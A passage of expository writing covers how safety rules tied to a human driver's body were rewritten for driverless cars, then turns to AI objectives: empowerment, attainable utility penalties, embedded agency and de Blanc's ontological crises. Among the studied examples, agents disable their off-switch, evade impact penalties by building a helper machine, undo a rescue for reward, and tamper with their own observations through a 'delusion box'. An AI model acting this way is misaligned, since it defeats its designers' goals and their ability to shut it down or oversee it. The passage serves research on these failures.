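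The new reading also permitted the hazard lights to flash automatically. The standard defines their switch as a "driver controlled device", which NHTSA had previously interpreted as ruling out automatic flashing. If the software is the driver, automatic flashing is driver-controlled. The agency saw no inconsistency, but it wanted to discuss with Google when the software would flash the lights.

### New wording for the crash standards

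Six years later, NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) amended the standards that protect people in a crash. The agency wanted to keep the existing level of protection while changing as little text as possible. It did not change the definition of "driver", because the word appears throughout the standards, including many outside this rule, and the crash standards could be fixed without deciding what a driver is.

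The table paraphrases four of the changes.

| Old wording | New wording | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "Driver's seat", with no definition | A seat with immediate access to manually operated driving controls | To separate seats meant for a driver from seats where a child might sit |
| A head-impact test skips part of the dashboard around the steering wheel | The test skips that part only if a steering control is present | To protect a passenger who sits where the driver used to |
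| Crash standards apply to trucks | They apply to trucks designed to carry at least one person | To leave out vehicles with nobody inside to protect |
| "Driver's side" | "Left side" | To show testers where to measure |

The first change matters most because the old standards assumed that an adult would occupy the driver's seat. They required the right front seat to have an airbag that either switched off for a small child or inflated gently enough not to cause serious injury, while tests of the driver's airbag used a dummy of a small adult woman. In a car without a steering wheel, a child could also sit on the left. The new definitions treat a left front seat without driving controls as a passenger seat, so it needs the same airbag protection for children, a belt that can hold a child seat, and its own light to show when the airbag is off.

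"Manually operated driving controls" are controls that an occupant can use for sustained, real-time steering or control of speed. Controls that are in position count even when nobody is using them. If a steering wheel folds away, the seat behind it is a driver's seat when the wheel is out and a passenger seat when it is stowed, and the manufacturer must certify the car in both states.

The definition still refers to hands, since "manually" means by hand, but the crash standards no longer assume every car has such controls. NHTSA describes the rules for a driver's seat as "if-equipped" requirements, so a car without the equipment meets them automatically. That does no harm here because a seat that stops being a driver's seat comes under the passenger-seat rules.

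The rules still have a gap for cars that both people and software can drive. If the steering wheel stays in position while the software drives, the seat behind it is still a driver's seat, but its occupant no longer has to be an adult. NHTSA had proposed that such a car should not move if it detected a child there. After reading the comments, the agency dropped the idea for the time being because it wanted to know more about the risk and other solutions.

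### Rewriting a clause by its purpose

These repairs suggest a method that also works for a robot's reward:

1. Work out what the clause was for.
2. State that purpose without the body part.
3. List what the old wording ruled out, and check that the new wording still rules it out.

The truck clause shows why the last step is needed. NHTSA first proposed to apply the crash standards to trucks with at least one "designated seating position", in order to exempt delivery vehicles that carry only goods. But the legal definition of a seating position includes a place for a wheelchair only in vehicles used for school transport, so a driverless truck with a wheelchair place and no seats might have been exempt even with a person inside. Disability groups had raised the prospect of such vehicles in their comments on other parts of the proposal, and NHTSA changed the wording to "designed to carry at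 least one person".

Rewriting the foot-brake clause carries a similar risk. S5.3.1 requires a foot control for the main brakes and an independent control for the parking brake, presumably so that one fault cannot disable both. A drafter who thought only about feet might replace the whole clause with "the driving system must be able to apply the brakes". That would let the software stop the car, but it would also allow a design in which a single faulty circuit disabled both brakes. The new clause would have to require two independent ways of braking to keep the old protection.

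Some rules assumed a driver's hand or foot only as a way to put the car in a condition that testers can check directly. Several crash tests require the car to be in neutral or to have its parking brake on, and testers have no obvious way to do this in a car without a gear lever. NHTSA left those clauses unchanged because the tests depend only on the car's condition, and manufacturers can explain how to produce it.

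### The foot brake ten years later

On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed to change the foot-brake clause itself. Vehicles designed only for automated driving would no longer need a hand or foot control for the brakes, according to Cannon's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement* (2026). NHTSA later extended the comment period by 30 days, to late August. The law firm Sidley notes in *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the old requirement still applies until a final rule takes effect.

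Earlier in 2026, NHTSA proposed exceptions for gear displays, windshield wipers and defrosters, and new wording for the location of the tyre placard. All of these proposals depend on the 2022 definition of manually operated driving controls. The agency's July 2026 announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, lists the changes still to come, including those to the standards on lighting, mirrors and stability control that caused Google trouble in 2016.

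Manufacturers can apply for temporary exemptions. In 2020 the agency granted one to Nuro for small delivery vehicles that carry no people. An early petition for a car without manual controls was withdrawn, and an application from Robomart for a low-speed vehicle was under review in July 2026.

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, initially certified that its car met federal safety standards even though it had no conventional controls. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022 and closed it in 2025 by granting an exemption for demonstrations. Just Auto reports that Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that its cars met all the standards. On 30 July 2026, Zoox received a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards, including the one on brakes, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes it as the first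 exemption of its kind for a passenger vehicle without manual controls and says Zoox must keep reporting data.

The Zoox car's four seats face inward, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). The agency's 2022 rule removed the assumption of a driver from the crash standards, but it still assumed that seats face forward and left other arrangements to further research.

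### What a rewrite can lose

Naming a body part often makes a clause easier to test. A tester can press a pedal with a known force or turn a steering wheel through a known angle. Mirror rules specify the view from the driver's eyes, using standard eye positions or a position suitable for a very large man. A clause that required software to "see" behind the car would express the purpose better, but software has no eye position, so the tester would have no defined place to put a camera.

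NHTSA's most frequent difficulty in 2016 was that it accepted the software as the driver for many clauses of the safety rules but had no way to verify compliance with them. A direct test of how well the software drives would solve part of the problem, but such tests are still in development. In July 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first performance standards for automated driving.

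Rewriting a rule around its stated purpose can also remove protections that the purpose doesn't mention. When NHTSA proposed exempting vehicles without occupants from the standard on window glass, California objected that the glass might also protect pedestrians and cyclists in a collision. The standard's stated purpose mentions only people inside the vehicle. NHTSA looked for crash data and research showing a benefit to people outside, found none, and adopted the exemption, promising to monitor the issue. That was reasonable given the evidence, but the data could also be missing because nobody had thought to measure the benefit.

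The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected more broadly that people need manual controls for emergencies that designers have not foreseen, and that manufacturers should keep them until automated cars have proved at least as safe. In its estimate for the 2022 rule, the agency counted a saving of about $995 per vehicle from leaving out manual controls and assumed that removing them had no direct effect on safety. It had been less sure in 2016, when it invited Google, in a footnote to its letter, to reconsider whether a brake pedal might sometimes be needed.

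Whether a safety rule should apply to a car without a human driver can depend on how broadly the drafter states the rule's purpose. NHTSA (2026) proposed exempting cars without manual controls from the rules on wipers and defrosters, describing these systems as providing visibility for a person driving. If that is their purpose, a car that no person drives does not need them. But one could also say that they let whatever is driving see the road in bad weather. A rule written for that purpose would require cameras and other sensors to stay clear in rain and frost, and the proposed exception includes no such requirement.

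## Objectives that assume where the agent ends

A rule can depend on an agent's body even if it doesn't mention any part of it. For example, "keep your options open" mentions no body parts, but an agent's options are the things it can do and notice, so they depend on its motors and sensors, and on which motors and sensors count as its own.

### Counting options in a corridor

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, measure options with a quantity called empowerment. It is the most information that an agent could send through the world from its motors to its own sensors. One can picture the agent leaving a message for itself: it acts, reads its sensors some time later, and tries to tell from the reading what it did. In symbols,

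empowerment = max I(A; S)

where A is an action, or a sequence of several, and S is the later sensor reading. I(A; S), the mutual information, is the number of bits that the reading reveals about the action, and the maximum is over every way of choosing actions at random. The result does not depend on what the agent actually does. Klyubin and colleagues compare it to removing the controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, which is the body.

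Empowerment was meant to guide an organism in any niche, including niches where evolution had not yet supplied a more specific drive. Sugar gives a bacterium more options, as social status does for a chimpanzee and money for a person, so one formula might cover all three. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, add that an agent could change its morphology completely and still have a comparable value. The measure is supposed to suit any body, while Sims's fitness functions only had to suit bodies made of blocks.

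If every action has one certain result, the formula reduces to a count:

empowerment = log₂(number of different readings the agent can bring about)

A robot in a corridor of five cells can move one cell left or right. If it senses its exact position, one move from an inner cell can produce two readings, so its empowerment there is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Adding a "stay" command allows a third reading and raises empowerment to log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits. But if the sensors report only "left end", "right end" or "neither", every command from the centre produces "neither", and empowerment there drops to 0.

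| Commands | Sensors | Moves ahead | End cell | Next to the end | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | Exact position | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left, right, stay | Exact position | 1 | 1 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Left, right | Ends only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Left, right | Ends only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.585 |

In the first row, all cells are equally good for a robot that maximises empowerment. Adding "stay" makes the ends worse than the other cells, because staying there has the same result as pushing against the wall. With the poorer sensors, the centre is the worst cell if the robot looks one move ahead and the best if it looks two moves ahead.

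Adding a second button for "left" doesn't change the robot's empowerment, because it produces no new sensor reading. But if a programmer packs two moves into each command, and the robot senses its position exactly, its empowerment at the centre rises from 1 bit to 1.585, because one command can now lead to three cells instead of two. The robot still can't reach any cell that it couldn't have reached with two separate moves. On an icy floor where a quarter of single moves go the wrong way, noise reduces the original 1 bit at the centre to about 0.19.

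Empowerment can be calculated for any body, but the behaviour it favours depends on the body's sensors and motors. It can still produce sensible behaviour. Klyubin and colleagues simulated a cart with a pole hinged on top. The agent could push the cart left or right, sensed the pole's angle, and always chose the push that led to the highest empowerment over the next ten pushes. It balanced the pole even though its objective did not include balancing, because a pole that has tipped too far falls whatever the agent does. An agent that sensed only the cart's position would probably have had much less reason to keep the pole up.

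They also used empowerment as a fitness function for evolving sensors. The simulated agent moved around a signal source. Its sensor had up to 20 sampling points and reported which one received the strongest signal. For agents up to 11 cells from the source, evolution produced compact clusters of points that roughly tracked the agent's displacement. For agents farther away, it produced arcs that gave only the direction of the source.

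In that experiment, Klyubin and colleagues limited the sensor's size and applied a small penalty for each sampling point. A less constrained search could exploit the measure. Suppose a panel that can show 1,024 patterns were placed in front of the corridor robot's camera, and the robot could change the pattern as it moved. Its empowerment in an inner cell would rise from 1 bit to 11, although it would have gained influence only over the panel.

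One remedy is to choose which readings count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in its formula as a matrix C, which selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. A designer could use C to keep position and drop the panel. But C is then a feature map that someone has to choose for each body, and a universal measure was supposed to make that unnecessary. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) deliberately treats empowerment as a property of the interface between an embodied agent and its environment, and doesn't claim that the measure is independent of the body.

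### Penalising changes in what the agent can achieve

Researchers have also considered penalising empowerment, on the theory that an agent with more control tends to cause larger side effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, object that empowerment is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding", as the double-move command illustrates. Their alternative, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals.

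The designer supplies a main reward R and some auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total discounted reward the agent could collect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The number λ sets how cautious the agent should be, and the division keeps the size of the auxiliary rewards from mattering.

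Suppose a factory robot earns 1 point for taking a short route that breaks a vase and 0.9 for going around it. There are also two auxiliary rewards, one concerning vases and the other a clean floor. If the robot did nothing, it could still earn 10 points under each, or 20 in total. Breaking the vase reduces these to 4 and 9, a total change of 7. With λ at 0.67, the default value Turner and colleagues used, the deduction is 0.67 × 7/20, or about 0.23. The short route is then worth 0.77, less than the 0.9 for going around, so the robot goes around.

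The auxiliary rewards don't have to involve vases. In five small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues drew them at random, 30 at a time, and found that as few as five could be enough. An ordinary learner got a crate permanently stuck in a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. The full version of their method, which planned several steps ahead, avoided all three failures and passed the other two tests.

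*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists some practical limits of the original method: it has to work out the best attainable score for every auxiliary reward, it has no principled way to set λ, and it gives no formal guarantee about how often the agent will exceed a chosen level of harm.

Turner and colleagues assume that the agent has an action, ∅, that amounts to doing nothing, and their penalty compares other actions with it. The effect of ∅ depends on the agent's body. A wheeled robot on a level floor can safely send no commands, but a drone that sends no commands to its rotors crashes. The drone's penalty would therefore compare every action with a crash, and staying in the air would count as a large change in what it could achieve.

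### When the agent builds a machine

The penalty counts only what the agent itself could achieve. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent might avoid the penalty by building a second machine.

Suppose doing nothing leaves the agent able to collect 10 points under some auxiliary reward. The agent instead builds a machine that could collect 1,000 and programs it to restrain the agent, so that the agent itself can still collect only 10. If the machine is part of the environment, the agent's ability has not changed and the penalty is |10 − 10| = 0. If the machine is part of the agent, the penalty is |1,000 − 10| = 990. The formula doesn't determine which is right, because Qᵢ takes the agent's list of actions as given. A gripper bolted to a robot's wrist would presumably count as part of the robot, but it is less clear whether a gripper across the room that the robot controls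 by radio would.

The problem affects gains in ability more than losses. An agent and its machine together can do at least as much as the agent alone, so if the agent has kept its abilities, the pair has too. But the pair may have gained many abilities that the agent alone has not. Unfortunately, the penalty on gains is important. Turner and colleagues included it because an agent that escapes being switched off has become more able to pursue its goals than if it had done nothing. When they penalised only losses, the agent disabled its off-switch.

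One reply is to use a measure that doesn't refer to the agent, such as a long list of facts about the world. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that building a machine doesn't weaken such a measure if the designer compares the world with one in which the agent never acted. But if the comparison starts afresh at every step, as in Turner's method, the machine undermines every measure. Once the machine is running, it keeps running whether or not the agent acts, so the agent can do nothing, incur no penalty and let the machine work.

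But Turner and colleagues had a good reason for starting the comparison afresh. In one of their tests, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that a conveyor belt is carrying towards destruction. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken. Comparing against that history works better when machines are involved, but it penalises the agent for as long as the vase survives, so the agent collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

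Turner has also proposed replacing the auxiliary rewards with the agent's main reward, and penalising the agent for becoming better able to earn it. The agent then has much less reason to build a machine that only holds it back, but it could still build one that pursues the main reward while the agent does nothing.

*Be Considerate* (2021) describes attainable utility as being about the agent's own abilities, and instead has the agent consider how its actions affect what other agents can do. The designer then has to decide who counts as another agent. If the new machine does, making it more powerful could count as helping others.

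*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates empowerment for a person acting beside a robot and treats the robot's behaviour as part of the person's environment. This protects against the panel trick, since the robot's own readings no longer count, but the calculation needs a list of the person's actions. If the list includes hand movements but not speech, a robot can stop responding to spoken requests without reducing the person's measured empowerment.

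### Moving the line

All these measures rely on the standard picture of reinforcement learning, in which actions pass from agent to environment across a fixed line and observations pass back. de Blanc's work on changing world models also keeps the agent's sensors and motors fixed. The line may not be fixed, though a robot's visible surface makes it easy to take for granted. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) recall the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may be an object in the surroundings or part of what the person acts and senses with.

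Even for a program with no body, the boundary between agent and environment can be drawn in several places. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers a program that learns video games from a shrunken copy of the screen. The shrinking step could be counted as part of the game or part of the player. The program behaves the same either way, but the best attainable score from a given state can differ, because a player that receives the full picture could in principle use details lost in the shrinking.

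Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and one available action, which earns 1 point in the first and 0 in the second. The learner can't tell the situations apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If whatever blurs them together is part of the environment, there is only one situation, the prediction is exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average of 0.5 points. If it is part of the learner, the prediction is wrong in both situations, and the theorem guarantees only −0.5, which is useless when no reward is below zero.

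Moving the line between agent and environment does not change what a fixed controller earns on average from the start, because anyone can run the controller and add up the points. It does change the best that "the agent" could have done. Objectives can therefore be sorted by whether they depend on what happened or on what the agent could do. A reward for distance travelled depends on what happened, so moving the line does not change its total. Attainable utility consists entirely of claims about the best the agent could do, and empowerment also concerns what it could do, so both can change even when nothing in the world has.

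Designers sometimes move the agent's boundary on purpose. *Towards Schema-based Learning from a Category-Theoretic Perspective* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) describes an agent design that puts sensors, motors and low-level control in a "Body" and everything else in a "Mind", partly so that one Mind can work in different bodies. The Mind has a stable boundary because the body is outside it. An objective defined over the Mind's options would still change with the body, as it would with any other change in the Mind's surroundings.

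### Agents inside the world they model

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a framework in which the environment computes the agent, much as a computer runs a program, and can alter the agent while it runs. The designer chooses the program, up to some maximum length, that gives the highest expected utility when placed in the world at the start. If the utility function scores what happens in the world, the designer doesn't have to decide whether a machine built by that program counts as part of it. But the designer still needs a utility function that can be applied to the world's history, and has to choose the terms in which to describe that history.

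Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call this general situation embedded agency. They contrast it with playing a video game, where the player sits outside the game and acts only through the controls. An embedded agent is made of the same kind of stuff as its surroundings. It can change itself or be damaged, and it is too small to hold a complete model of a world that includes it.

Such an agent needs a way to locate itself in its own model. A physical model of the corridor might describe walls, wheels and switches, but it won't specify which switch produces the signal that the robot receives as "left end". A bridging rule links the physical model to the agent's experience. When an engineer moves a sensor, the physical model needs only a small correction, but the old bridging rule may now be wrong for every signal.

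Learning the rule from experience can be impossible. Suppose the robot with end sensors commands "left" many times and then receives the signal for "right end". The wires from the sensors may be crossed, in which case the robot is at the left end, or the wires to the motors may be crossed, in which case it is at the right end. Because the corridor is symmetrical, both explanations fit everything the robot will ever observe there. If its task is to leave a parcel at the left end, it needs opposite commands depending on which explanation is true, and it can only find out using information from outside the corridor, such as a wiring diagram.

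### Looking for the boundary by experiment

An experiment might find the boundary between an agent and its environment, which is hard to draw by hand. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

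Their simplest case is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, 0.30. The experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn about the change. A mouse that switches to left has adapted, which marks its choice as a decision.

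The experimenter also cuts causal links to find out what the mouse is after. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means to getting cheese. The mouse would still respond to changes in how it gets cheese even if getting cheese had no further effects, so cheese is the goal. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into algorithms and prove that, under certain assumptions, the algorithms correctly identify the decisions, the goals and which goals belong to which agent.

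The boundary they find can extend beyond the machine to include the process that created it. If a heater starts cooling the room, an ordinary thermostat carries on as before, so it fails the test on its own. The thermostat and the process that created it pass together, because its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. Most trained controllers are like the thermostat, because the training process adapts to a change in what their actions do, but the controllers no longer adapt once training stops.

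This reasoning would often group Armstrong's machine with its builder, since the builder would have made a different machine in a different world. But if the machine can also adapt by itself, it passes the test alone. The test can therefore support two answers about where the agent ends, while an impact penalty needs a single answer.

Kenton and colleagues face a similar choice in actor-critic learning, a common method in which one part of a program acts and another estimates how well the first is doing. Their algorithm identifies the two parts as agents with different goals, but they also model the system more coarsely, as having a single agent. They acknowledge, in a line that Abel and colleagues quote, that whether one finds an agent depends on the variables in the causal model.

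Abel and colleagues go further, arguing that whether something is an agent depends on choices of this kind, including where its boundary lies and what counts as a goal. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and proof to later work. The dependence on variables is enough to cause trouble for anyone writing an objective. An experimenter who models "the robot" as one variable can't find a boundary inside it, but might find several after giving each joint its own variable.

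## Translating a goal into a new model of the world

An agent that learns about the world can replace the variables in its own model. If its goal refers to the old variables, the goal may then have no meaning. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move. If it adopts a quantum model that has no atoms among its objects, it can no longer look up how they move. People can go through something similar. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis*, a reference page on an online forum, describes a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the motives that depended on it.

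A designer could prevent the crisis by never letting the agent change its model, but de Blanc points out that such an agent would not be very powerful. He proposes that programmers write the goal for a model they understand, and that a fixed procedure translate it into other models. Ideally, before anyone switched the agent on, the procedure would translate the goal into every model the agent might adopt.

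### Two models and a map between them

The procedure works on finite state models, in which the world is always in one of a finite list of states. The agent sends a motor symbol, such as "left", the world moves to its next state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol, such as "left end". The agent never sees the state itself.

Two kinds of matrix describe the model completely. Each motor symbol has a transition matrix T, whose column j gives the probability of each next state if the world is now in state j. The model also has one output matrix A, whose column j gives the probability of each sensor symbol in state j. A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 the new one.

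The utility function U covers only the old states. To score the new ones, de Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each new state to an old one. The new utility function is then

U∘φ

which means "translate the state with φ, then score it with U". The map can be uncertain. If a new state corresponds to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, it is worth 7. So φ is a matrix too, with a row for each old state and a column for each new one.

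de Blanc sets three requirements for φ:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on how anyone has labelled the states.
2. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match them exactly.
3. If they have nearly the same structure, φ should be nearly an exact match.

He expects the third to be useful because both models describe the same reality, so both should resemble it and therefore each other. That is reasonable for two maps of one corridor, but less obvious for classical and quantum physics, which can make the same predictions about a warm room while representing its state very differently.

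To find φ, de Blanc asks how well each model can simulate the other. This takes a second map from old states to new ones, which he writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. To predict the effect of "right" in the new model, one translates the new state into the old model, applies the old matrix for "right", and translates the result back. The two maps should make such predictions as accurate as possible in both directions, and they should also make the two models agree about sensor readings. In symbols, they should minimise

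Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where each sum runs over the motor symbols x. (The formula printed in the paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ in place of A₀φ, and a similar product in the last term. Those matrices have the wrong dimensions to multiply, so the version here follows the paper's text.)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns. When the true result is certain, the divergence is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the approximation assigned to that result. This is 0 bits when p is 100%, 1 bit when p is 50%, and 2 bits when p is 25%. The divergence is infinite if the approximation assigns zero probability to something that happens.

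### From four cells to five

de Blanc tested the procedure on a corridor robot like the earlier one with poor sensors, which report only "left end", "right end" or "neither". This robot believes that its corridor has four cells. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for the fourth cell and 0 for the others. The robot then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

A simple search from random starting values found several different solutions. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

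| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end cell in the new model corresponds to the same end cell in the old one, and the extra cell in the middle is about half old cell 2 and half old cell 3. Because U gives value only to old cell 4, the new utilities are the last row of the table: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The robot should still go to the right end.

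The agent's goal could also be read another way. In the old corridor, the right end was also the cell three steps from the left end. In the new corridor, these descriptions refer to different cells, and de Blanc concedes that someone might, "stretching plausibility a bit", prefer new cell 4, one step short of the end. Under the criterion, new cell 5 corresponds to old cell 4 because they behave alike. In both, pushing right has no effect and the sensor reports "right end", while neither is true of new cell 4.

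The match is good at the ends and poor in the middle. Suppose the robot moves right from new cell 3 to new cell 4. In the old model, it starts in cell 2 or 3 with about equal probability, so the move takes it to cell 3 or 4. Translating that result back with the φ⁻¹ that de Blanc reports gives a 50% chance that the robot is at the right end and only a 36% chance that it is in new cell 4. Even with no move, a robot in new cell 3 has only a 28% chance of returning to that cell when its position is translated into the old model and back, although de Blanc describes this round trip as close to recovering the initial information.

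This doesn't matter for a goal about the right end, but it slightly distorts a goal with finer gradations. If the old cells were worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, the new ones are worth 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4. The steps near the ends are now worth twice as much as the steps in the middle, although nobody intended this.

jimrandomh's post *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* (2011) prompted a short discussion of the paper on LessWrong. One commenter thought the subject involved so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was "highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes if one swaps the two distributions. The lopsidedness is defensible, since one distribution is standing in for the other. The infinite costs are more troublesome. Imagine that the sensor could also report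 "fault", but never did so in the old model. If it sometimes does so in the new one, every possible φ gives that report a probability of zero, so every φ scores infinitely badly and the criterion can't rank them.

de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is not practical for large models. A toy gas of 100 atoms, each of which can only be fast or slow, has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, and φ would need a row for every one of them. The procedure therefore says nothing usable yet about the temperature example that opens the paper.

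### A new body and a mirror image

In the corridor example, the robot's model changes but its body stays the same. De Blanc assumes that the motor and sensor symbols are "fixed properties of our agent's embodiment", and he leaves it to others to extend the algorithm to cases where sensors and motors are replaced. The same example shows how much depends on this assumption.

Suppose engineers give the robot new motors with two commands, X and Y, and don't specify which one moves it left. They also replace its sensor with one that reports only "end" or "middle". The robot explores, learns that there are five cells, and numbers them from the end that X leads to. X moves it left, so its cell 1 is the left end, but the robot can't tell.

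The criterion no longer applies as written, because it compares each new transition matrix with the old matrix for the same command, and the commands all have new names. The old output matrix also has three rows, while the new one has two. The obvious fix is to merge "left end" and "right end" into "end" in the old model, try both ways of pairing X and Y with left and right, and keep the better score.

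Both ways score exactly the same. Start with the φ in the table and pair X with "left". Now reverse the order of the columns, so that new cell 1 corresponds to the old right end, and pair X with "right" instead. Every prediction about X under the first pairing turns into an equally accurate prediction about Y under the second, because the corridor looks the same from either end. The sensor can't separate them either, as both ends now produce the same reading. But the new utilities are

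first map: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1

mirror-image map: 1, 0, 0, 0, 0

With the second map, the robot goes to the left end and stays there, which fully satisfies its translated goal. Which map the search finds depends on chance, because the search begins at random.

It takes both changes to produce the tie:

| Motor commands | Sensor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Left end, right end, neither | The original map wins |
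| Unknown | Left end, right end, neither | The sensor shows which map is right |
| Known | End, middle | The commands show which map is right |
| Unknown | End, middle | The two maps tie |

de Blanc's requirements do not help. The second asks for an exact match between models with the same structure, but a symmetrical model matches itself in more than one way. The first rules out using labels, and the word "right" in the goal was only a label once nothing in the robot's body distinguished right from left.

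Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, met the same limit in a method for making one body imitate another. For every two situations in the demonstration, the method compares the distance between them with the distance between the corresponding situations in the imitator's world, so nobody has to say which joint matches which. But a path to the left has the same internal distances as its reflection to the right. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method recovers the best behaviour only up to changes that preserve distance, which include reflections. In practice, they found a correct policy by running the method several times from different random starts, which still requires someone to recognise the correct one.

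The trouble comes from allowing commands to be renamed, which is unavoidable when the body changes. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) contrasts two ways of comparing states. Bisimulation, the idea behind de Blanc's criterion, compares the effects of the same concrete action in both states. A homomorphism between decision problems can match an action in one state with a differently named action in another. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) uses this freedom in the task of balancing a pole on a cart, where pushing left in one situation is equivalent to pushing right in its mirror image. A learner can safely treat the two situations as one because the goal in both is a balanced pole, but the goal "right end" has no such symmetry.

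Further tasks can rule out the mirror image. In *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019) use demonstrations of several tasks by two bodies to learn a map between the bodies that works for every task. More tasks usually leave fewer such maps. In the corridor, both the correct map and its mirror image would fit any number of demonstrations of "stop in the middle", but only the correct map would fit one demonstration of "go to the right end" in each body. This method requires somebody who can already control the new body well enough to demonstrate the tasks.

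The robot's memory might be enough to identify the right end. If the robot was there when the engineers replaced its parts, and nobody has moved it, then the end it now occupies is the right one. De Blanc's criterion can't use this fact, because it compares the two models and ignores what the agent believes about its present state. A person could also tell the robot with a single yes or no. A square room with the goal in one corner would take two such answers, because the room's symmetries can map the goal to any of the four corners.

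### Goals about signals

One way to avoid translation is to define the goal in terms of percepts, the signals that arrive through the agent's sensors. These signals stay the same when the agent revises its model of what causes them. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, tries to maximise the numbers that arrive on a reward channel.

This works in the original corridor, where a robot with the goal "receive the signal 'right end'" needs no φ when four cells become five. But the goal depends on the robot's body. Once the new sensor reports only "end", the robot can no longer receive that signal, and changing the goal to "receive the signal 'end'" would make both ends equally good.

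de Blanc has a more general objection. People who build an agent want it to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, which the agent may find easier to manipulate than the world. The robot could trip its own sensor instead of walking down the corridor. The temperature agent could hold a warm cloth against its thermometer.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made this precise with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Suppose an agent expects an average reward of 0.9 without the box, and could use the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step. If P is its estimate of the probability that the box exists, it expects an average reward of at least P from using the box. It expects at most 0.9P + (1 − P) from not using it, since the reward can't exceed 1 even if there is no box. Using the box has the higher expected reward once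 P passes about 0.91, and an agent can become more certain than that by exploring.

The LessWrong page *ontology identification* explains why it is nonetheless tempting to define goals in terms of percepts. AIXI's models of the world are arbitrary computer programs that predict its sensory input. A programmer knows what the predicted input means because it has to match real data, such as the images from a webcam. But nobody knows a general way to inspect such a program and find out how many diamonds there are in the world it models. A programmer can therefore give AIXI a goal about pictures of diamonds, but not one about the diamonds themselves.

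### Searching the new model for a match

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, wanted goals about the world that an agent could still pursue after learning its own model of it. He uses his dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them, so he concludes that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs in his mental model, although he built that model from observations.

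His agent likewise works in two steps. It first infers a model from its actions and observations, then computes utility from that model. The designer can't know in advance what the model will contain, so the goal begins as a specification, such as a name, description or picture, and the program searches the learned model for something that fits.

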